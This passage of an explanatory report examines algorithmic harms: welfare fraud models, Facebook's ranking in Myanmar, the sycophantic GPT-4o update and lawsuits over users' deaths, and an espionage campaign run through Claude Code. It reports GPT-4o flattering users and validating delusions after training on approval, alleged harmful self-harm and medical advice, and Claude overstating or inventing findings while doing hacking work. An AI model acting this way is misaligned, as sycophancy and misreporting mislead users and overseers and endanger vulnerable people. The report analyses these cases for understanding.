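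Officials also used the scores more widely than the ministry had thought. In December 2021 it told parliament that the investigations into organised fraud had not used the model. Four months later it admitted that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments and could pass them on to investigators. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores with other government partnerships had not directly caused cuts to benefits, but nobody can now reconstruct every use of them.

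The all-or-nothing rule probably did far more damage than the model. Without the model, the office would still have had the same staff to check claims, and the older threshold would have selected many of the same kind of people. The model would still have subjected foreigners and poor single parents to more checks than others if the rule had not existed, which is a wrong in itself, but most errors in their claims would have led to small repayments. The size of the harm therefore looks structural, the joint result of a political demand for toughness, a harsh law and an overstretched office. The nationality indicator is different, because identifiable people chose it and could have left it out.

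### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took the yearly income that a welfare recipient's employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then honestly claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds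 automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes the scheme's victims as already vulnerable and poor.

In Michigan, a system called MiDAS went further and made fraud findings itself. It ran the state's unemployment insurance from October 2013, and until 2015 it could issue these findings without human review, with penalties of up to four times the disputed sum. It spread people's earnings evenly across weeks, including weeks they had not worked, and sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer opened. The state first reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and found that 93% were wrong. The full review, finished in 2017, put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 fully automatic findings and 44% for 22,589 findings with some human involvement.

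Neither system needed machine learning. Like the Dutch model, both used a weak statistical sign as grounds for suspicion, and the accused person then had to prove innocence. All three agencies also tended to treat silence as confirmation. In the Dutch childcare cases, 7,946 of 18,306 requests for information brought no documents, and some of those parents had probably moved, misunderstood the letter or been afraid of it. Police officers make much the same mistake when they arrest someone mainly because of a face recognition match.

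An Australian Robodebt victim with a full set of payslips could show exactly where the averaging went wrong, but a Dutch parent could not dispute the learned model's score, which even the official on the case had never seen. Robodebt still ran for about four years, although anyone could check its formula, because the government kept defending it. Human review also provided little protection. A Dutch official decided every case the model selected, but under a rule that left little room for mercy, and in Michigan almost half of the fraud findings that involved a person were still wrong.

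## Facebook's ranking of posts and the violence in Myanmar

From August 2017, Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, burned hundreds of their villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Facebook was then the main source of news for much of the country, and it carried many posts expressing hatred of the Rohingya. People wrote these posts, but Facebook's automated ranking system determined who saw them. Any harm from the ranking came indirectly, through what people read and then did, so it is much harder to measure than the Dutch risk model's effect on the families it scored.

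### How a feed ranks posts

A ranked feed starts with a pool of posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and sometimes from strangers. A model predicts how likely the user is to like each post, react to it with an emoji, comment on it or share it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the weight of an emoji reaction. The Washington Post reported in 2021, based on leaked documents, that starting in 2017 Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes.

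| Post | Like (1 point) | Emoji reaction (5 points) | Comment (10 points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry recipe | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.45 |
| Cousin's wedding photo | 40% | 4% | 5% | 1.10 |
| Rumour that the neighbours plan an attack | 8% | 12% | 10% | 1.68 |

The user is five times as likely to like the wedding photo as the rumour, but the rumour ranks higher because angry people react and comment. The sum includes no measure of anger or truth. The ranking depends on the weights. With one point for a reaction and four for a comment, the wedding photo would score 0.64 and the rumour 0.60.

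A rumour that ranks above other posts tends to extend its lead, because the people who see it comment, the comments help it reach more people, and its author learns what kind of post gets attention. Judge Ryan Nelson described this loop in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a Ninth Circuit ruling in a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees. To illustrate what the refugees alleged, he compared a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry with a false post about a Rohingya conspiracy.

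### Facebook in Myanmar before August 2017

Military rulers censored all publishing in Myanmar until 2011, when about 0.23% of the population used the internet. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reports that when the country opened up, phones came with Facebook installed, and shopkeepers often created profiles for their customers. From July 2016 people could use a basic version without paying for data. Facebook had an estimated 10 million users there in 2016 and 20 million in 2018, in a country of about 50 million people.

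The company hired very few people who could read what these users wrote. In mid-2014 its staff admitted that it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, has never disclosed how many such moderators it employed during the violence of 2017. It said it hired "dozens" more in mid-2018.

Facebook had plenty of warning that it could contribute to violence in Myanmar. In July 2014, a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl in Mandalay, and deadly riots followed. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook to stop the riots. Between 2012 and 2017, activists repeatedly asked the company to act, and some travelled to its headquarters in California to warn staff that it risked contributing to a genocide.

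One of the company's responses may have made things worse. It released a set of "flower speech" stickers that people could post under hateful messages to promote peace. Matt Schissler, one of the activists, said the ranking system counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people.

Much of the hatred came from the army. Transcend's summary of an October 2018 New York Times investigation describes a propaganda campaign that the military ran on Facebook over several years. In August 2018 Facebook removed pages that looked like independent news and opinion but covertly spread the military's messages. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes, analysed posts from July to December 2017 on 43 of the pages removed that month. The period studied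 began 55 days before a Rohingya armed group's attacks on 25 August, which preceded the army's campaign of violence.

Some of the anti-Rohingya posts came openly from the army's leadership. On 1 September 2017, while villages were burning, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on his own Facebook page that Myanmar "has no Rohingya race". Facebook banned him the following year.

### What three inquiries concluded

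The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017, before the worst of the violence. A year later its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's report, published in August and September 2018, more cautiously called the role of social media "significant" and recommended an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world violence.

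Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy and business network, which kept editorial control of the work. BSR worked on its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) between May and September of that year. Warofka (2018), writing for the company in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment "anodyne" and disputed news stories that had treated it as a confession.

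Neither inquiry directly examined the ranking system. Amnesty did so in September 2022, five years after the violence, using interviews and internal Meta documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. It concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm and that its algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement.

### Hosting, moderation and ranking

Most accounts of the case mix together three different accusations: that Facebook hosted hateful posts, that it failed to remove them, and that its ranking spread them further than they would otherwise have spread.

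Nobody disputes that Facebook carried the military's messages. This alone is weak evidence that Facebook contributed to the violence, because the military also had its own newspapers and broadcasters. But few people had a strong reason to trust those outlets, whereas on Facebook the messages appeared among posts from friends and family.

The evidence that Facebook failed to moderate is very strong, and the company has largely conceded this. The UN mission repeatedly reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor. People had shared it more than 1,000 times, with comments calling for his death, and the mission described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". More moderators would not have solved the whole problem. According to an estimate in an internal document from July 2019, Facebook acted against about 2% of the hate speech on the platform, even after it had hired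 more people.

Of the accusations against Facebook, the claim that its ranking of posts amplified hatred has the weakest evidence from Myanmar itself. Amnesty's most precise figure concerns a video by U Wirathu, a monk who led campaigns against Muslims. Meta's staff found that over 70% of its views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video after the one a user has chosen. This shows that Facebook's recommendations could spread hatred in Myanmar, even from a man it had supposedly banned. But the staff investigated the video in 2020, three years after the expulsions, and automatic play is a different feature from the ranking of posts.

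The evidence from before August 2017 is less direct. Schissler's story about the stickers concerns 2014. An aid worker who received death threats in 2017 remembered that the vilest comments got the most reactions and appeared first. Internal research in 2016 concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, but this finding was not specific to Myanmar. All of this evidence suggests that ranking helped spread hateful posts, as would be expected of a system that rewards comments and reactions. But nobody outside the company has been able to compare how many people saw these posts with how many would have seen them in an unranked feed.

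A change that Facebook announced in January 2018 cannot explain the violence of August and September 2017, though critics often cite it. The change gave more weight to comments, reactions and shares between people, but the earlier feed already ranked posts by engagement, so the timing doesn't clear the company of responsibility. Leaked documents about the feed of 2019 or 2020 also describe a system that had changed since the worst violence.

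Even strong prothat Facebook's ranking amplified posts would not show how much those posts added to the killing. The army had driven roughly 200,000 or more Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. Soldiers did most of the killing in 2017, and their commanders did not need viral posts to order it. Some of the clearest links between online messages and violence also did not depend on ranking. In September 2017, chain messages warned Buddhists and Muslims that the other group was about to attack, and mobs reportedly then attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns. People forwarded these messages to one another, so a feed without ranking would not have stopped them.

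Facebook could still have contributed to the violence, because local civilians joined in many of the attacks and a public that believed the rumours was less likely to object to the army's campaign. The army evidently thought Facebook's audience was worth years of covert work. Facebook probably made the violence somewhat easier, partly because of how it ranked posts, but no published evidence supports an estimate of how many more people would have escaped harm without it.

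The army's campaign was misuse, but the ranking system's part looks more like structural harm, because Facebook earned more when people stayed longer and other businesses adapted to that. From 2016, a programme called Instant Articles paid publishers in Myanmar according to the clicks and views they got on Facebook. Successful publishers could earn thousands of dollars a month, about ten times the average salary. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate media, but by 2017 only two did, and by 2018 none. Victoire Rio, who studied these sites, found that many spread stories against the Rohingya and that some of the owners were motivated only by money. Even so, identifiable managers decided how many moderators to hire after the 2014 riots, and could have decided differently.

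### Experiments on feeds

Researchers have tested the effects of ranking by randomly assigning people to different feeds. Academics and Meta staff ran the largest of these tests together on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,391 Facebook users. For three months, some of them saw posts in order of time instead of in the usual ranked feed. They spent much less time on Facebook. The share of uncivil posts in their feeds fell by almost half, which suggests that ranking had favoured such posts, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their political attitudes, including dislike of the other party, did not detectably change. A parallel test on 21,373 Instagram users found no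 detectable change in attitudes either.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 users. The researchers reduced the content that treated users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Critics later pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its normal feed around the election. The ranked feed in these comparisons may therefore have been tamer than usual.

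A smaller experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did change attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 1,256 users during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For ten days the extension moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared the size of this effect to roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United States.

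The two sets of results are compatible because a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out, while the extension moved only the posts most likely to cause hostility. A two-point effect is small overall but large for a period of ten days.

These experiments do not settle what happened in Myanmar. They measured survey answers in a country with many other sources of news, whereas for many people in Myanmar Facebook was more or less the whole internet. They changed the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends and politicians went on using the normal one, so they could not detect effects on a whole society. They also measured averages, and violence can depend on a few people. If a feed pushed one user in a thousand towards joining a mob, that would be 20,000 people among 20 million users, but only about 23 in a study of 23,000, which is probably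 too few to notice.

Meta's own records would be better evidence. Facebook (2018) promised to preserve data for investigators, including content from the accounts and pages it had removed. With that data and logs of what people saw in 2017, investigators might be able to make the same kind of calculation that Meta's staff made for Wirathu's video.

### Meta's reply and the lawsuits

On the day the UN mission published its report, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). The company said it was improving its technology for finding hate speech, and later reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. These statements concern moderation rather than ranking. When Amnesty asked what the company had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Meta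 said its investments since then had been "significant" but that it could not discuss the earlier period because of litigation.

Rohingya refugees began legal proceedings in the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2021. The plaintiffs in the American case sought at least $150 billion. A district court dismissed that case because they filed it after the two-year time limit.

On 28 April 2026 the appeal court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and under the court's earlier decisions, recommending posts to users counts as publishing. The judges also noted that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated posts against the Rohingya differently from others. The formula in the invented example above puts the rumour first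 even though it ignores the subject of every post.

All three judges thought their court had interpreted the immunity too broadly, and two of them would exclude recommendations from it if precedent allowed. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objected that the judges could have ruled on the time limit alone and had gone out of their way to discuss the immunity. The plaintiffs then asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request, as Curley (2026) reported on 4 June in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Because the case ended before any trial, the judges assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not examine whether Facebook's ranking had contributed to the violence.

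## ChatGPT's sycophantic update and the lawsuits over users' deaths

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with users too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. Dozens of other lawsuits followed.

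Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update came out, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The lawsuits concern how GPT-4o and later models behaved over a much longer period.

### How approval became a reward

OpenAI used people's reactions to help train its model, much as Facebook had used them to choose which posts to show. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

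Suppose a user plans to quit his job and put his savings into a café whose rent would probably exceed its income. An honest answer would warn him about the rent, while a flattering one would praise his courage. The scores below are invented.

| | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
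| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The honest answer scores higher overall as long as approval counts for less than about 43% of the total. Above that, training makes flattery more likely, even though nobody at the company asked for it and the main signal still gives the honest answer a higher score. The user also presses the button right after reading the answer, so their approval can't reflect whether the café later fails.

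OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later it gave a more complicated account. The update had combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

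The company called this an early assessment and did not give the real weights. The explanation fits what happened, but it rests on OpenAI's own investigation, and outsiders cannot test it by rerunning the training with the thumbs-up reward removed.

### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on people trying to misuse the model but also covered questions about suicide and health. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up rates, preferences between answers and how much they used ChatGPT.

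The users in this trial seemed to like the update, but the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model trained to win approval would probably do well. None of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophantic behavior.

Staff who tried the model by hand came closer to finding the problem. Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

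OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with it, and late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI acknowledged that the update had flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Neither explanation includes a count of people harmed, so the extent of the harm from those few days is unknown.

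This was misalignment by Shah and colleagues' definitions, because the model pursued approval in a way its developer had not intended. The case is unusually clear because the developer itself described the unwanted behaviour and a likely cause within about a week of the release.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents found the conversations on his phone after he died and filed them as evidence with their lawsuit on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January 2025 gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him draft a farewell note.

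The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted on the warnings. They say that, before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI tried to keep users engaged by removing a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide.

In November 2025, OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he found information elsewhere, and that he got past warnings by claiming to be inventing a character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's filing, which attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

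Much of this is compatible with what the parents allege, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give harmful answers in between. The hundred referrals help OpenAI show that a safeguard existed, but they also suggest that the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But the conversations could still have made a difference, since a bad answer may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

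"Misuse" is also an odd word for this, since a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can foresee that some of them will be suicidal.

The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined it with 11 other suits and paused them all until a new judge could take over. OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines, who had sued more than two months before most of the others, opposed it. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a joint team of lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated litigation.

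By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines' case was still pending almost 20 months after their son's death, and no verdict had established what part ChatGPT played in the death.

### The other lawsuits

In a petition on file with the Superior Court of California, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs or families blamed sycophancy directly. They alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to "mirror and affirm user emotions", and that its memory, humanlike manner and constant availability made people depend on it. Four of these suits concern deaths, and in the other three the users themselves are suing over psychological harm.

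The accusation of sycophancy is most plausible when a user already held a false belief. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate alleges ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. Her estate has sued separately.

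In April 2026 a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's case continue, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it was too similar to the one in state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the killing.

In other cases, the main accusation is that ChatGPT helped someone who already meant to do harm. Families of victims and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, allege that the accused gunman consulted ChatGPT. British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting at a school and accuses OpenAI of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, the attackers misused ChatGPT, and the question is how well OpenAI guarded against such misuse.

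Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that OpenAI argued in the Florida cases that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product at all. A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would weaken the many other suits that treat it as a defective one. The families amended their complaints, and OpenAI asked the court on 25 November to dismiss the amended versions too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

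The legal immunity that ended the Rohingya refugees' case against Meta is a less obvious defence here, because ChatGPT composes its own answers.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking a drug that controlled her seizures. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal, at times encouraged her to hide it from her doctors, and told her not to worry when her symptoms returned.

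A New York Times review of her chats found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a test found very little of the drug in her body. This makes the medical evidence for causation stronger than in most of the other cases, though no court has ruled on it.

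Some accusations are much weaker. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Courts have also acted without deciding who was right. The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing (*ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The man's former girlfriend had said that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions about her.

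Eight state attorneys general brought a consumer protection case against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for presenting its products as safer than they were. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and keep them engaged.

That charge fits the April update poorly, because OpenAI withdrew a version that its trial users had liked. It could still be true of the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored. Internal records of why the company chose certain features would be much better evidence than the chats alone, and the lawsuits may make some of those records public.

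The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often these harms occur, because lawyers recruit clients and publicity about one death leads other families to search a relative's phone. Counts from the AI Incident Database have a similar problem. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped 11 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 under chatbots and violence, self-harm or other personal risks. He warned that such clusters partly reflect what the editors had been researching. The group includes a school stabbing in Finland and a killing in Maine, and almost all the incident titles contain "allegedly", "reportedly" or a similar word.

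### A million users a week

In October 2025 OpenAI published the first large estimates of how many of its users were in distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

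TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts weekly users at more than 800 million. For 800 million users, the percentages come to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with strong attachment. These groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once.

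The estimates themselves are also uncertain. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose only 0.02% of users really had signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would report the same 0.07%, but about 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged would be false alarms. The system might also miss people who hide their symptoms, so the true number could be higher. OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms were a problem and said its estimates might change materially.

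Even perfect counts would not show whether ChatGPT causes these problems. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. The percentages would be the same whether ChatGPT had made a tenth of these people worse or persuaded a tenth of them to see a doctor. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, fared without ChatGPT.

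### Experiments and patient records

The best evidence about sycophancy comes from experiments on ordinary disagreements. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

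People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This supports OpenAI's explanation of its mistake, since users preferred answers that made them less willing to reconcile. But the participants' conflicts were with friends and relatives, and the effect on someone who believes his mother is spying on him could be larger, smaller or different in kind.

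Experiments on chatbots and delusions have mostly used invented patients, because it would be unethical to expose real ones to a chatbot that might make them worse. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso, Foschini and colleagues wrote 16 conversations in which a user's beliefs become steadily more delusional over 12 messages, and ran each on eight models. They scored every answer from 0 to 2 for how far it confirmed the delusion. The average was 0.91, and the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the answers that called for one. Because scripted users do not react to what they read, the test cannot show how the models' answers affect people.

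In a longer trial, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice, for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

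Clinical evidence is thinner. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases. But a patient whose delusions worsened while he was using ChatGPT might have got worse without it.

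OpenAI's own tests suggest that a model's behaviour can improve considerably. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. But the clinicians agreed with one another on what a good answer was only 71% to 77% of the time. In the company's automated test on mental health, acceptable answers rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the new version, though OpenAI had written both the test and the standard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the cases were deliberately hard, so the error rates do not describe normal use.

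Together, these studies make it likely that sycophantic answers strengthen some people's false beliefs. They do not show how often this leads to psychosis or death, and they cannot establish what happened to any one person in the lawsuits.

### Age checks, a retired model and new laws

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch even when user trials look good. It later routed sensitive conversations to models it considered safer, expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks.

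OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, limit its use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from users' behaviour whether they were under 18 and applying stricter rules to those who seemed to be. Adults wrongly treated as under 18 can prove their age.

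These measures can alert a parent only if the family has linked the accounts. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age and that he had asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died, but that nobody warned them.

OpenAI had by then retired GPT-4o. It had first tried to do so in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored the old model to paying customers within days because many of them were attached to it. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. That was a day after the estimated date of Bowen Wan's death and more than two months before Mathias Habib's death. If Habib's parents' account is right,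 the problem extended beyond GPT-4o.

Lawmakers have focused on chatbots that people use for companionship. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators of "AI companions" to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A California law in force since January 2026 has a similar requirement, and also makes operators remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It lets people sue if a violation injures them.

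The parents of a 13-year-old girl have already invoked the California law against Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped their daughter plan a suicide that she did not attempt. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that she had been using Gemini on a school-issued computer. Google replied that it had built crisis hotline information into its AI search features. The case may test whether a law written for companion chatbots also covers a general assistant that a teenager uses as a companion.

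## The cyber-espionage campaign run through Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, detected hackers using the model to break into companies and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002 and said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November and said it believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The case counts as misuse because the hackers meant to steal data. People disagree about how much of the work Claude did, and nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic.

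Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Daily Wire reported that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal there were four and that the US government was not among the victims. Some news coverage confused targets with victims. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

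The hackers took account details and system configurations, and searched one technology company's databases for proprietary information. They also seem to have passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate their losses, so outsiders cannot judge how large the harm was. During its ten-day inquiry, Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

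### What people decided and what Claude did

People chose the targets and built the software framework that assigned tasks and tracked the results. The framework ran on Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude can carry out long series of actions by itself. Claude looked for weaknesses in each target's systems and tested them. After a successful break-in, it collected data and sorted it by intelligence value. It also kept detailed records so that another operator could take over later.

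The operators approved the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates in its shorter public summary that each hacking campaign involved four to six such decisions. In one of the full report's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing what it had found.

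Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company did not say how often Claude made these errors, a figure that would help show how much work the operators still had to do.

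Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the campaign more modestly than the report did. He told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, which people had done. A person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could test them. Klein said the operation was the most autonomous misuse his team had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

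### What "80 to 90 per cent of the work" can mean

Anthropic says Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but it is not consistent about what counts as work. In most of the full report, the figure refers to "tactical" work, which would leave out choosing targets and building the framework. But the report also says people contributed 10% to 20% of "total effort", and the public summary says AI performed 80% to 90% of "the campaign". Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of activity, the number of requests and other patterns in its logs, but did not publish a calculation.

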